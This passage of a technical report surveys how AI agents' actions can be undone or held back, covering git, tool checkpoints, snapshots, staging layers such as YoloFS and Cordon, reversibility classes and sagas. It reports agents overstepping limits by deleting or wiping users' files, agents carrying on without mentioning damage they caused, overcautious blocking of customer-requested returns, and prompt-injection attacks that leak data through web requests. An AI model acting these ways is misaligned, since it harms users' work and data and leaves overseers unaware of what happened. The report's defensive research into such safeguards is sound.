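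Thirteen problems is a small sample, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. A model from late 2026 would probably get more repairs right the first time and need undo less often. STRATUS also benefited from a quirk of the benchmark in eight of the ITBench problems, where restarting the failing component removed the injected fault. Chen and colleagues point out that a restart wouldn't fix lasting faults such as a wrong setting.

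According to *Always-On Agents*, researchers study rollback as a mechanism but almost never measure how well it works. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, lists STRATUS's undo among the recommended practices for agents, but finds that the evidence for these practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

### Git

Most people who use coding agents have no undo agent. They have git, and whatever their tool saves for them.

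Git stores the history of a folder as a series of commits. Each commit records the full contents of every tracked file, meaning every file added with `git add`, along with the author, the time, a message and a pointer to the previous commit. Git takes the contents from the index, a list of what the next commit will hold, which `git add` updates. It labels each version of a file with a code computed from its bytes, so a file that stays the same across fifty commits is stored only once.

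Suppose a user commits a folder at 9:00 and then works on `paper.tex` until 11:00 without committing again. In that time the user also writes a script, `figures.py`, but never adds it to git. Git ignores a third item, the `data` folder, because the user listed it in the `.gitignore` file. At 11:00 an agent deletes all of this but leaves git's own records intact.

The command `git restore paper.tex` brings back the paper as it stood at 9:00, but the two hours of writing are lost. `figures.py` and everything in `data` are also lost, because git never stored a copy of either. If the user had run `git add paper.tex` at 10:30, git would have stored that version and the command would restore it, even without a commit.

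Ignored files leave a larger gap in git's protection than it may seem, because people often tell git to ignore large or sensitive files, and Zhong and colleagues note that some of these are hard to replace. Of the reports in their study where they could tell whether the user recovered, 31% describe an easy recovery, for example with a git command. Another 29% describe a recovery that took substantial effort, such as going back to backups. In 17% the user permanently lost part of the work, typically whatever wasn't yet committed, and in 23% the user lost everything affected. People are more likely to post about a disaster than a quick fix, so these figures probably understate how often git is enough to recover the work.

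Git protects committed work much better than uncommitted work. Say the agent commits its changes at 11:05 and then runs `git reset --hard HEAD~1`, which moves the branch back by one commit. The 11:05 commit disappears from the project's history, but git still lists it in the reflog, a log of where the branch has pointed, and `git reset --hard HEAD@{1}` restores it. By default git keeps reflog entries for 90 days, or 30 days if the commit no longer belongs to any branch's history. The log exists only on the machine where the work happened, so a fresh copy of the project from a server doesn't include it.

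Several everyday commands do discard work that git can't bring back:

- `git reset --hard` replaces every tracked file with the committed version. Any edits since the last commit disappear.
- `git restore paper.tex`, or its older form `git checkout -- paper.tex`, does the same to one file, using the version in the index.
- `git clean -fd` deletes untracked files and folders. With `-x` added, it deletes ignored ones too.
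- `git stash drop` throws away changes that somebody had set aside. An expert may still find them for a while with `git fsck`, which searches for stored data that nothing points to any more.

People also use these commands to undo things. An agent that runs `git checkout -- .` to undo its own bad edit will wipe out the user's uncommitted edits too, without warning.

Setting changes aside with `git stash` is much safer, because `git stash pop` puts them back. Dmitry_Razumovskiy reported in *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD* that the code editor Cursor had stashed changes during an agent session and that all uncommitted changes had vanished from the folder. The company replied that this was a bug and that `git stash pop` should recover the work.

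This suggests committing before giving the agent a task and again after each step. That works well for tracked files but depends on the user remembering to do it, and many of the tools' own features exist because users forget.

### Checkpoints in coding tools

Claude Code automatically backs up a file before the agent changes it with one of its editing tools. Each user prompt marks a checkpoint. Typing `/rewind` lists the session's prompts, and the user picks one and chooses whether to restore the files, the conversation or both. Restoring the files deletes any that the agent has created since that prompt and returns those it has changed to their earlier contents. Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and, by default, deletes a session's copies about 30 days after it last saved one. After that, a rewind may end with the message "No files were restored".

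Shell commands remain the weak point. Suppose a user first asks Claude Code to correct a date in `notes.txt`, which it does with its editing tool, and then asks it to free some space, so it runs `rm paper.tex`. Claude Code has a copy of the notes but not of the paper, because no editing tool has touched the paper. If the user opens the rewind menu and picks the second prompt, there are no tracked file changes to reverse, so the menu offers only to restore or summarize the conversation.

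According to Anthropic's guide for developers, a rewind does restore a file changed by a shell command if an editing tool had already changed that file in the main conversation. So whether a rewind can undo `sed -i`, which edits a file from the shell, depends on whether an editing tool had changed the file first.

Anthropic lists other gaps:

- Subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts, make edits that a rewind usually doesn't restore. The exception is a certain kind of skill (a packaged set of instructions) that runs in the foreground during the user's own turn. For the rest, Anthropic recommends git.
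- Claude Code normally doesn't record edits that the user makes by hand, or that another session makes, unless they happen to affect a file that the current session has also changed.
- A rewind skips symbolic and hard links, which make one file appear under more than one path, and shows a warning with the number of files skipped. Before version 2.1.216, a rewind wrote and deleted through such links, so it could alter files outside the project.

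None of this is hidden. Anthropic describes checkpoints as quick recovery within a session and tells users to keep using git for anything permanent.

Cursor gives much the same advice. Its checkpoints are stored on the user's machine, separately from git, and cover the agent's changes but not manual edits. The editor deletes them automatically after a period the documentation doesn't specify. A staff reply in *Cursor 3*, a forum thread about the 2026 version of the editor, confirms that Cursor still creates a checkpoint at each prompt on which the agent changes code. In another thread, *First class support for temporary changes*, a user complains that restoring sometimes brings back only some of the changes, especially after manual edits to the same files, and recommends committing to git after every step. That is one person's experience, but it is consistent with checkpoints that track only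 the agent's changes.

According to Google's *Checkpointing*, Gemini CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, saves the whole project when the user approves a tool that modifies files. It commits the files to a separate "shadow" git repository in the user's home directory, which leaves the project's own git history unchanged. It also saves the conversation and the pending tool call. The `/restore` command restores the files and the conversation and proposes the tool call again, so the user can change or drop it.

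Because the copy holds all the project's files, it can also undo some of the damage done by shell commands. If the agent edits `notes.txt` with its editor and then runs `rm paper.tex`, the commit from just before the edit still contains the paper. If the `rm` comes first, there may be no commit to restore it from. Google leaves the feature off unless the user turns it on in a settings file, so many people who would benefit from it probably aren't using it.

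Docker's agent keeps a shadow git repository for each working folder, and its `/undo` command restores files but leaves the conversation unchanged. GitHub's Copilot CLI takes a snapshot of the workspace at every prompt. This only works in a git repository with at least one commit, not in an ordinary folder of documents.

OpenAI built an undo feature for its coding agent Codex and then withdrew it. According to the change note *feat: git tooling for undo*, Codex wrote a "ghost commit", a git commit that no branch or tag points to, and later used `git restore` to return the files to that state. Untracked and ignored files stayed as they were unless Codex had explicitly included them. OpenAI later switched the feature off by default and disabled the command, as recorded in *chore: un-ship undo*. OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* lists `/diff` for viewing changes, `/review` for having them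 checked and `/fork` for copying the conversation, but no command for reversing a file change. The same page tells users to save or commit important work before they exit.

In */undo and Conversation Pollution in Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user asks for the `/undo` command back and cites the maintainer Eric Traut, who had answered that people commit with git or rely on Codex to undo its own work. The user objects that undo also removes mistakes from the conversation, where a false premise can mislead the agent for the rest of the session. That seems a fair point about the conversation, but committing with git works well for files. Relying on Codex to undo its own work is a much weaker option, because without a saved copy the agent has to reconstruct the old text from whatever remains in its context.

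Replit runs the user's whole project on its own servers, so it can save more than the other tools do. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a checkpoint includes the files, installed packages, settings, conversation and contents of the connected database. A rollback restores the database only if the user selects it, and it doesn't change the production database, which real customers use. The agent creates checkpoints at milestones, such as after finishing a feature or before trying to fix a serious problem, and each one is also a git commit. Users can roll forward again after a rollback. Once they make new changes, the later checkpoints move to an alternate branch of the history. Because the agent saves at milestones, a user could lose more work than with a tool that saves a copy at every prompt.

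### Snapshots

In 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues examined, the harm reached beyond the project folder, to system files, personal files or secrets. Git and most checkpoints can't undo damage there, but a snapshot can, because it works on storage as a whole. Any program that deletes a file, whether `rm`, a Python script or an editor, has to go through the filesystem, so it doesn't matter which one the agent used.

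Copying an entire disk before every task would be too slow, so snapshots use copy-on-write. The filesystem divides data into small blocks, often 4 KB each, and keeps a list of which blocks make up which file. A snapshot saves this list without copying the data. When a program later changes a block, the filesystem writes the new version somewhere else and keeps the old one for the snapshot.

Take a 10 GB project in which an agent rewrites 200 MB.

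1. Before the snapshot, the project takes up 10 GB.
2. Just after the snapshot, it still takes up 10 GB, plus a tiny amount for the list.
3. The agent rewrites 200 MB, or about 49,000 blocks. The filesystem writes 200 MB of new blocks and keeps the 200 MB of old ones.
4. The total is now 10.2 GB, where a full copy would have brought it to 20 GB.

The saving grows with the number of snapshots. If the agent makes 50 tool calls on a 10 GB project, each rewriting 200 MB, and the filesystem takes a snapshot before each one, the project and its snapshots use 10 + 50 × 0.2 = 20 GB. The project and fifty full copies would use 510 GB. Most tool calls change far less than 200 MB, and many only read data.

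If the agent deletes the whole project, the snapshot keeps all 10 GB, and the disk gains no free space until somebody deletes the snapshot. The same happens if an agent runs `rm paper.tex` to make room. A user who then deletes old snapshots to free the space also loses the chance to recover the paper.

Snapshots exist at several levels. Filesystems such as ZFS and Btrfs have them built in. A volume manager, which sits underneath the filesystem and divides up the physical disks, can take them for filesystems that don't. A snapshot of a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, captures its entire disk and often its memory, so restoring it also brings back installed programs and, if the memory was saved, whatever was running.

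Because they work at such a low level, snapshots don't record who changed what. Zhong and colleagues point out that ZFS and Btrfs snapshots combine changes from every program and person, so rolling back a whole filesystem may also discard work the user has done since the snapshot. Copying one file out of the snapshot avoids this, if the user knows which file to look for. These filesystems also use their own storage formats, so someone with an ordinary Linux disk would have to move the data first. A snapshot restores data only as it was when the snapshot was taken, so if the system takes one every night, a deletion in the afternoon can still lose that day's work.

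### One transaction per tool call

Several systems from 2026 try to close that gap by saving a state around every command the agent runs. They borrow the database idea of a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a layer that sits between the agent and the real filesystem. When the agent runs `rm paper.tex`, YoloFS notes in memory that this path is now absent and adds a line to a journal. The file stays on the disk, but the agent can no longer see it. After each command YoloFS marks a snapshot in the journal and shows the agent a list of the files that changed. The agent can then return to any earlier mark, and since the journal keeps abandoned attempts too, it can also go forward again. The agent can't release its own changes to the real disk. At the end the user reviews the net changes and either releases or discards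 them.

The list of changes matters because users can't undo damage they haven't noticed. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened. Most users noticed right away, but 10% found out later and 8% hadn't noticed at all.

An evaluation of YoloFS tested whether an agent that sees the changes its commands make will catch harmful ones. It used 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly does damage, such as a code checker that also deletes source files. Claude Code on its own let the damage happen in 10 tasks, and in the other it took the program apart and asked the user first. With YoloFS, the same agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8 tasks without special instructions to look for it. After running the code checker, it saw that two files were gone, remarked that this was odd for such a tool and undid the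 change.

In the other three, the agent saw the changes and considered them normal. One script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original, and the agent assumed this was how the deployment worked. YoloFS was still holding those changes, so a user could reject them during review. The result of 8 out of 11 can't be taken as a general rate, since the projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code. Spotting two missing files in a build that touches thousands is presumably harder.

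Slowness used to be a good reason not to save this often. OverlayFS, a standard Linux component, can also hold an agent's changes in a separate layer, but each further snapshot adds another layer, and the computer may have to search them all to find a file. *TClone* (2026), which makes live copies of a whole desktop so that an agent can try several things in parallel, rejects OverlayFS for this reason. Zhong and colleagues found that OverlayFS failed altogether at around 50 snapshots. YoloFS keeps the history in its journal and only the current state in memory, so file operations don't slow down as snapshots accumulate. It read and wrote a large file at within 2% of the speed of Ext4, an ordinary Linux filesystem. In a realistic test that involved preparing and building changes to the Linux kernel, YoloFS matched Ext4 except for 3.5 extra seconds to release more than 100,000 files at the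 end, while OverlayFS was 18% slower.

*Planarian* (2026) reports a similarly small slowdown for a different design, which takes a snapshot of the agent's sandbox (the isolated environment it runs in) after each tool call. On nine system administration tasks, this added 1% to the running time, against 20% for a method that saves a full snapshot every time. On a set of tasks in operating software services, it added less than 3%, against 59%. An agent spends much of its time waiting for the language model, and a short snapshot can finish during that wait, while a longer one delays the agent.

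*Aegis OS* (2026) gives each agent its own copy-on-write version of the project. It uses a feature of Apple's and some Linux filesystems that clones a file without duplicating its data. Where the filesystem lacks this feature, it makes ordinary copies, which would take up 10 GB for the project above. The agent may take snapshots and roll back any number of times, but moving its work into the real project requires approval or a permission granted in advance.

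YoloFS and *Aegis OS* both let the agent make mistakes in private and check its work once, before the changes are applied. This seems a better use of the user's attention than a prompt for every command, at least for files. But nothing the agent does takes effect until someone reviews it, which may not suit a job that runs overnight.

For the user's own files and machine, the mechanisms compare as follows:

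| Mechanism | When it saves | What it brings back | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git | When somebody commits | Tracked files as of any commit, whatever program changed them | Uncommitted edits, untracked and ignored files, everything outside the repository |
| Claude Code checkpoints | At each prompt | Files that the main agent changed with its editing tools | Most changes by shell commands, most subagent edits, linked files |
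| Cursor checkpoints | At each prompt on which the agent changes code | The agent's changes to the code | Manual edits |
| Gemini CLI checkpoints, if switched on | Before a file-editing tool runs | All project files as they were at that moment | Damage by a shell command before the first checkpoint, and files outside the project |
| Replit checkpoints | At milestones | Project files, packages and settings | Work since the last milestone |
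| Filesystem or volume snapshot | On a schedule or on request | Every file on that filesystem or volume | Changes since the last snapshot, and other disks |
| Virtual machine snapshot | On request | The machine's whole disk, and often its memory | Changes since the last snapshot, and folders shared with the real computer |
| YoloFS | After every command | Every file change the agent made, until the user releases it | Changes the user has already released |

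## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone, and holding back the rest

Restoring a saved copy can't undo a sent message or a payment, and checking every action would interrupt the user over harmless edits. A middle approach is to let the agent take actions that can be undone and hold back the rest, but this requires a way to tell them apart before the agent acts.

### Five classes

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes. The examples below are real tools for git and for the SQLite database.

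| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed | `git_diff_staged` shows the changes waiting for the next commit | Act |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the agent can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | `git_commit` records a new version, and moving the branch back removes it | Act, then tell the user |
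| R2, compensable | A further action reaches a state the user accepts as equivalent, at a limited and known cost | `create_table` adds a table, and dropping it may leave a small trace | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | `git_reset` clears the list of staged changes, which may have held a version of a file that exists nowhere else in the folder | Ask each time |
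| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or offset the effect | `write_query` changes database rows, and the change is final when the call returns | Never act alone |

R3 also includes any change to passwords, access rights or the availability of a service. A person may still authorize an R4 action. A call with several effects gets the class of its worst one.

The software treats any call it doesn't recognize as R4. If nobody has classified the tool that runs `rm paper.tex`, for example, the agent has to ask first. The people who run the agent can lower the deletion to R1 by declaring what they will save, how they will restore it and how long they will keep the copy. Before each call, the software must confirm that the copy exists and log it, or the call goes back to R4.

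Saving a copy of `paper.tex` justifies letting a call edit that file, but not letting the same call edit another file or pay a bill. No declaration can lower a disclosure's rating, so uploading the paper to a public web host stays R4.

The classifier checks that somebody has declared a recovery procedure and that the copy exists, and it depends on that person being right about the rest. It doesn't make the copies or carry out the recovery.

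### How well the labels hold up

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol. They put 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Their software asks a person before using any tool in R2 or above, which covers 172 of the 203 tools that change anything, or 85%. For these tools, sorting by reversibility is therefore not very different from asking before every change. Coding agents would presumably make more R1 calls, because they spend more of their time editing files.

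Besides the flag for tools that reach outside systems, the protocol has flags for tools that only read and tools that can destroy data. Waghmare and Sufi translated these flags into classes. A read-only tool becomes R0 and one that reaches outside becomes R4. Of the rest, a destructive tool becomes R3 and any other becomes R1. They could compare these classes with their own labels for 481 tools, and 118 differed. The class from the flags was higher than their label for 85 tools and lower for 33.

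Some of the differences were unavoidable, because a tool's author has no flag for "this can be refunded" and so no combination of flags produces R2. Others affect what the agent may do. For 20 tools the flags would let the agent proceed where the registry label would make it ask, and for 41 the flags would make it ask where the label would let it proceed.

The labels are drafts, so those 118 differences aren't necessarily errors in the flags. An AI system helped write the labels, and only Sufi reviewed them, again with AI help. Sufi looked at 150 tools and rated 148, approving the AI's proposed ratings in batches for 139. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The AI also made mistakes, such as proposing R0 for a browser search tool when it overlooked an option that writes the results to a file.

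The R1 labels matched the review least often. Of the 31 tools that the registry calls restorable, the review left one in R1 and moved 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4. Much of the disagreement concerned unsettled definitions, such as whether it matters that an outsider might notice the change, or who has to be able to reverse it. But R1 is the only class in which the agent may change something without asking, so putting a tool there when it belongs in a higher class does real damage. In one case in Waghmare and Sufi's recovery tests, the usual undo for `git_commit`, an R1 tool, also didn't restore everything.

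### Replaying old runs

Waghmare and Sufi tested the classes on records of 2,158 agent runs from two benchmarks, marking each call where a given rule would have made the agent stop and ask. AgentDojo plants an attacker's instructions in the data that agents read, and τ²-bench simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The agent in every run was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

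Their version of the classes includes a session guard. Once the agent has read any data, the guard raises every call that could send data out to R4, unless somebody has approved the destination. They compared it with simpler rules:

| Rule | Attack actions stopped, of 29 | Stops in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before anything that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
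| Classes with the session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Classes, with web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The last row shows that the whole gain over the read/write rule, 29 attacks caught instead of 18 for nine extra stops, depends on not counting web visits as ordinary reads. If they are counted that way, the classes stop the same number of attacks as the read/write rule. Loading a web page can leak private data because the request goes to somebody else's server, and an attacker can have the agent put the data in the address. A read/write rule that also stopped web visits would probably do about as well as the session guard.

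The 29 cases are also a selection, because the attackers reached their goal in 47 runs and Waghmare and Sufi could tie the success to a particular action in only 29 of them. They replayed records instead of running the agents again, so we don't know what an agent or a user would have done after a stop.

The classes did little to reduce interruptions, although fewer interruptions are half the case for the middle position. Of 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a stop, against 118 under the read/write rule. Letting saved copies make private file changes restorable in the replay removed only one stop from the harmless runs and 14 from the runs under attack. These benchmarks contain few file edits, so the result may not apply to coding.

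### Searching for the undo first

*POLAR* works out the class of an action by searching for a way to reverse it. Before a tool runs, the program looks for calls that would undo it, and refuses the call if it finds none that are good enough. A person has to write down beforehand how each tool can be reversed, with a weight w between 0 and 1 for how confident they are. There are five cases:

- Another tool is an exact inverse. The score is w.
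- The action is reversible under some condition, such as a deadline. The score is w if the condition holds now, and 0 otherwise.
- Another tool compensates for it at a loss. The score is w × (1 − loss).
- The action uses something up for good. The score is 0.
- The action has an effect on the outside world. The score is 0.

A sequence's score is that of its weakest step, and the program rejects any sequence that scores below 0.80. Suppose an agent changes a seat, which it can change back exactly (score 1), and books a flight that it can cancel for a fee. If the person is 95% confident and estimates the loss at 10%, the booking scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so the sequence also scores 0.855 and goes ahead. If the agent also tries to send an email, the sequence's score drops to 0. Taking the lowest score makes sense because, in an average, many harmless steps could outweigh the email.

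*POLAR* tested this on τ²-bench with six fairly small models and three kinds of customer service, running each combination 150 times. Task completion scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. Four of the six models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on the airline tasks. On the shop tasks, gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Qwen3.5-27B, which had the best airline and phone company scores on its own, did worse in all three settings.

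The shop suffered, probably because the program blocked actions that customers had asked for. It stopped gpt-oss-120B from returning delivered items 150 times and from exchanging them 103 times. A customer who sends back a pair of shoes wants the return to go through, and doesn't care that the agent can't reverse it.

The airline gains may come from blocking changes rather than from the search. The airline rules contain no exact inverses, so when *POLAR* allowed only exact inverses, the program refused nearly every change. That version still gained 0.087 points over its baseline, while the full version gained 0.080 over its own baseline. A weak model that makes wrong changes to bookings seems to benefit from being stopped, whatever the reason. The scores measure whether the agent finished the task, and nobody labelled which blocked calls would have done harm.

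### When the user changes the task

Zhai and colleagues instead sort actions to decide how much to undo when the user's wishes change partway through a task. Their reversible, compensable and irreversible classes roughly match R1, R2 and R4. Their fourth class, idempotent, covers actions that change nothing outside the agent, such as reading a file.

Their formula for the idempotent class is looser than their description. It requires only that doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once, which is also true of deleting a file. Anyone implementing the scheme in software should follow the description.

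Suppose an agent is nine steps into planning an indoor dinner when the user asks for an outdoor barbecue instead. The algorithm finds the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. It keeps everything before that action, undoes what it can from there on, and replans the rest. In one run of this task, it kept eight steps and compensated for one. An agent that started over discarded all nine and ran out of steps before finishing.

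Zhai and colleagues ran 1,008 trials with DeepSeek-V3 on three simulated tasks, and another model graded the results from 1 to 5. The algorithm scored 3.07, about the same as undoing everything and restarting (3.17), while carrying on with the new request without undoing anything scored 2.78. The algorithm discarded 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for restarting.

The algorithm needed fewer actions such as cancelling bookings than restarting did, but it used more tokens (the units of text a model processes), about 137,000 compared with 117,000. The test also suited the algorithm well, because every change of mind contradicted the first compensable action the agent had taken. The tools were simulated, so the test didn't involve real airlines, which might refuse a cancellation.

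Besides changing the tools, Zhai and colleagues recommend delaying irreversible steps until later in the task, so the user has more time to object.

### Holding effects until the whole task is checked

Staging systematically delays those steps, as YoloFS does for file changes. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to messages and other outgoing effects.

Their example is an agent that investigates a system failure. It reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them, writes a note on how to fix the problem and prepares a message for the team's Slack channel. Each step is reasonable by itself, and a gate that checks each call separately would probably allow all of them. But the key, or something derived from it, could end up in the message.

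Cordon handles the task as follows:

1. It intercepts each tool call. File changes go into a private copy of the workspace, which the agent can read as if the changes were real.
2. The Slack message goes into an outbox, along with its destination and a record of the results it was based on.
3. Cordon tracks which results came from which, so the summary counts as derived from the logs even if the key no longer appears in it word for word.
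4. At the end, it checks everything together: the chain from the logs to the message, what the user has authorized and every pending change.
5. If the check passes, it releases the file changes and then the message. If it fails, it discards the files and cancels the message. A person may have to approve a particular item first.

This avoids a weakness of classifying commands in advance. In one test, a helper command with a routine-looking name secretly added data to the settings for SSH, the standard tool for logging in to remote machines. Cordon ran the command in isolation, found the changed file and blocked the change. In another test, a clean-up command stayed inside the folder it was allowed to touch, but Cordon stopped it because it would have deleted too many files.

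Chen, Dong and colleagues tested defences on 45 risky tasks. A plain agent let the harmful effect through in all 45. Stand-ins for existing defences, such as prompt filters, sandboxes and output scanners, stopped 14 in time, noticed 5 afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45, but this is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers designed the tasks around five kinds of risk that only show up across several steps, which is what Cordon looks for. The result still shows that checks on single calls can miss such risks.

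Cordon did no measurable harm on ordinary tasks. The agent solved 90.0% of one benchmark with it and 87.5% without it, and solved all of another in both cases. When a person approved everything, the average risky task took 31.4 seconds, up from 25.6. That person must have answered quickly, and someone who was away would add much more time.

Cordon can only hold back what passes through it. It can't protect against a plugin that contacts a service by its own route, so Cordon either refuses the call or records the call. Cordon can't take back a message it has released.

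Holding an action back also causes problems. An agent that books a flight needs the confirmation number and arrival time before it can choose a hotel, and it has neither while the booking waits in an outbox. The seat may sell in the meantime. Staging suits actions at the end of a task whose results the agent doesn't need, such as sending a report to the team. For bookings, it is usually better to act right away and be able to cancel.

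### Sagas: compensating in reverse order

Database researchers faced a version of this problem in the 1980s. A long transaction can delay others by tying up parts of a database. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting it into a sequence of short transactions, called a saga, that other transactions can run between. The system guarantees that either all the steps finish or compensating transactions run to amend the completed steps.

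A saga consists of steps T₁, …, Tₙ, and each step Tᵢ has a compensation Cᵢ. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs Cⱼ₋₁, then Cⱼ₋₂, and so on back to C₁.

Suppose an agent is booking a trip, and the user has no use for the flight or the hotel without a car:

1. T₁ books a flight for $400. The log records the confirmation number, F17, and that cancelling costs $50.
2. T₂ books a hotel for $300, number H82, with free cancellation until Friday.
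3. T₃ tries to rent a car, but none are left. The step fails, so there is nothing to compensate for.
4. C₂ cancels hotel booking H82, and the hotel returns $300.
5. C₁ cancels flight F17, and the airline returns $350.

The user has lost $50 and has no trip, so they are not back where they started. The flight booking is R2 at best on Waghmare and Sufi's scale.

The agent undoes its most recent step first and works backward, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If it creates a folder and then puts a file in it, an ordinary command can't delete the folder until the agent removes the file. The algorithm printed in Zhai and colleagues' paper goes through the discarded steps oldest first, which would fail here.

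Some steps cannot be undone. If a trip includes a non-refundable concert ticket, an agent booking it should buy the ticket last, once it has the flight, hotel and car. Microsoft advises cloud developers to run irreversible steps only after all critical checks have succeeded. Its guidance on sagas describes a "pivot transaction", a point of no return after which the system no longer undoes earlier steps. The remaining steps must be safe to repeat until they succeed.

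### Sagas for language models

Ordinary software runs a fixed series of steps, so a programmer can write a compensating action for each one beforehand. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, and it may no longer have a hotel's confirmation number when it needs to cancel the booking.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) addresses the forgetting by storing the bookings, the reasons for them and the dependencies between them outside the model's conversation. Separate small agents check the plan. In the paper's example, a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne, the system pairs each of five bookings with a cancellation under the seller's rules. Chang and Geng say that the system returns to its original state after a failure, but cancelling the flight in their example incurs fees.

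They tested their ideas in March 2025 on scheduling problems, which involve no real bookings. In one, a family had to prepare a Thanksgiving dinner, and somebody had to stay at home while the turkey was in the oven. When a flight delay forced a change of plan, Claude 3.7 sent the host out and left the oven unattended, although the rule was still in its instructions. This is decent evidence that a model shouldn't be relied on alone to keep track of its constraints, though models have improved a lot since.

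*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles most of the recovery outside the model. RAC logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the problem looks temporary, then looks for an alternative, and finally runs the compensating actions for earlier calls in reverse order. It then reports the outcome to the agent. A developer can specify that `cancel_flight` reverses `book_flight`, or the tool's author can state it in the tool's description. If neither has done so, RAC uses a language model's guess.

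In their test closest to the trip above, an agent must book flights for three people, but the system is set up to reject the third booking. The agent should then cancel the first two. With the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, an ordinary agent and one with detailed recovery instructions both failed in all three attempts, while SagaLLM succeeded once and RAC twice. With the stronger GPT-5.4, all four approaches failed every time. Perera and colleagues suspect that the stronger model made things up, but three attempts are too few to tell. They also had to repair the SagaLLM code before it would run, so the comparison with it is rough.

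RAC reads the log to decide what to undo, which is more dependable than asking the model to remember. But it has weak points:

- If it finds no compensation for a tool, it assumes the tool had no effect. This is the opposite of Waghmare and Sufi's rule that an unknown call is R4. Perera and colleagues chose it because an error for every tool without an inverse would interrupt harmless ones such as `print`. With an email among the steps, however, RAC would cancel the bookings and leave the email uncorrected.
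- If a compensation fails, the rollback stops and reports an error. In the trip above, if the hotel refused the cancellation, the flight would stay booked until a person stepped in.
- Trying again can duplicate an effect, as with the subscription payment whose confirmation was lost. Cordon guards against this for outgoing effects by attaching a key to each one, which helps it avoid sending the same one twice after a crash.

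Asking about unknown calls before the task starts would fix the problem with emails. A person would label `print` as R0 once, and the agent would never have to ask about it again. This would be a modest amount of work for a company with thirty tools, but a lot for an agent that finds new tools by itself.

### What a class can't tell you

All of these schemes depend on someone's description of what a tool does, and descriptions go out of date. If a storage company introduces a soft delete, which hides data at once and erases it only after a waiting period, a deletion that was R4 may become R1 or R3. It is more dangerous when a company shortens its waiting period or starts notifying customers of every change, because an old R1 label then lets the agent take an action it can no longer undo. Similarly, the program in *POLAR* may approve a call if its rules list a way to reverse the action but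 omit an irreversible side effect.

A tool's name also isn't enough to classify an action, because the effect depends on the arguments. Waghmare and Sufi therefore classify each tool by its worst use and add rules for narrower uses that are safe. They warn that these rules must recognize forms known to be harmless, rather than just check that alarming words are absent. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that writes. Their software gave the expected answer in all 738 checks, but they had derived those answers from the same rules the software used.

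The shell is the hardest case because this single tool can do anything, so its worst use is R4. An agent that asks before each shell command will interrupt the user constantly, but writing rules to exempt the safe commands requires predicting what a command will do. Weld and Etzioni's planner avoided this problem by using only commands that a programmer had described. Staging removes the need to predict changes to files, because Cordon can run the command on a private copy and inspect the result.

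The classes also don't account for how bad the harm would be. A one-word email to a client is R4, because the client will have read it. A $5,000 purchase that the seller will refund for a small fee is R2. Under the suggested rules, the agent must never send the email on its own but may make the purchase within a budget approved in advance. Waghmare and Sufi say the classes don't replace spending limits or judgments of severity. Severity alone doesn't work well either. In their replay, the rule that stopped only high-severity actions led to far fewer stops than the others, but it missed 20 of the 29 attacks.

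## Effects that no rollback reaches: messages, API calls, production data and leaked credentials

A saved copy can restore only what it covers. Any change or disclosure outside that storage is an external effect, and the larger the share of an agent's harm that is external, the weaker the case for relying on undo. There seems to be no good measure of that share. Waghmare and Sufi classify 57% of the tools that change anything as R4, their irreversible class, but those labels don't show how often agents use each tool. Among Zhong and colleagues' cases, 42% reached beyond the project folder. That figure is a closer measure of real harm, but it includes damage elsewhere on the user's machine that a snapshot would have covered.

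### The output commit problem

Engineers who build fault-tolerant systems, which keep working when parts of them crash, met this limit long before AI agents existed. They call it the output commit problem, where "commit" means making something final and has nothing to do with git. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents restored from checkpoints, cites two classic treatments, Strom and Yemini's *Optimistic Recovery in Distributed Systems* (1985) and a 2002 survey of rollback recovery by Elnozahy and colleagues.

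Suppose a bank's server handles a $100 withdrawal from an account that holds $500.

1. The server saves its state at noon, with the balance at $500.
2. At 12:01 it lowers the balance to $400 in memory and tells the cash machine to pay out.
3. At 12:02 it crashes, before saving again.
4. It restarts from the noon copy, with the balance at $500.

The customer now has $100 in cash and $500 in the account. The rollback restored the server exactly to its noon state, which has no record of the withdrawal, but it can't recover the cash.

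If the server had sent its 12:01 message to another of the bank's own computers, the bank could have rolled both machines back to noon and let them repeat the exchange. Rollback works inside a system because every part that received a message can be restored to its state before the message arrived, which isn't possible with customers, printers or other companies.

So before a system sends anything to the outside world, it must ensure that it can recover its state at the time of sending, whatever fails afterwards. Here the server must write the $400 balance to disk before it tells the machine to pay.

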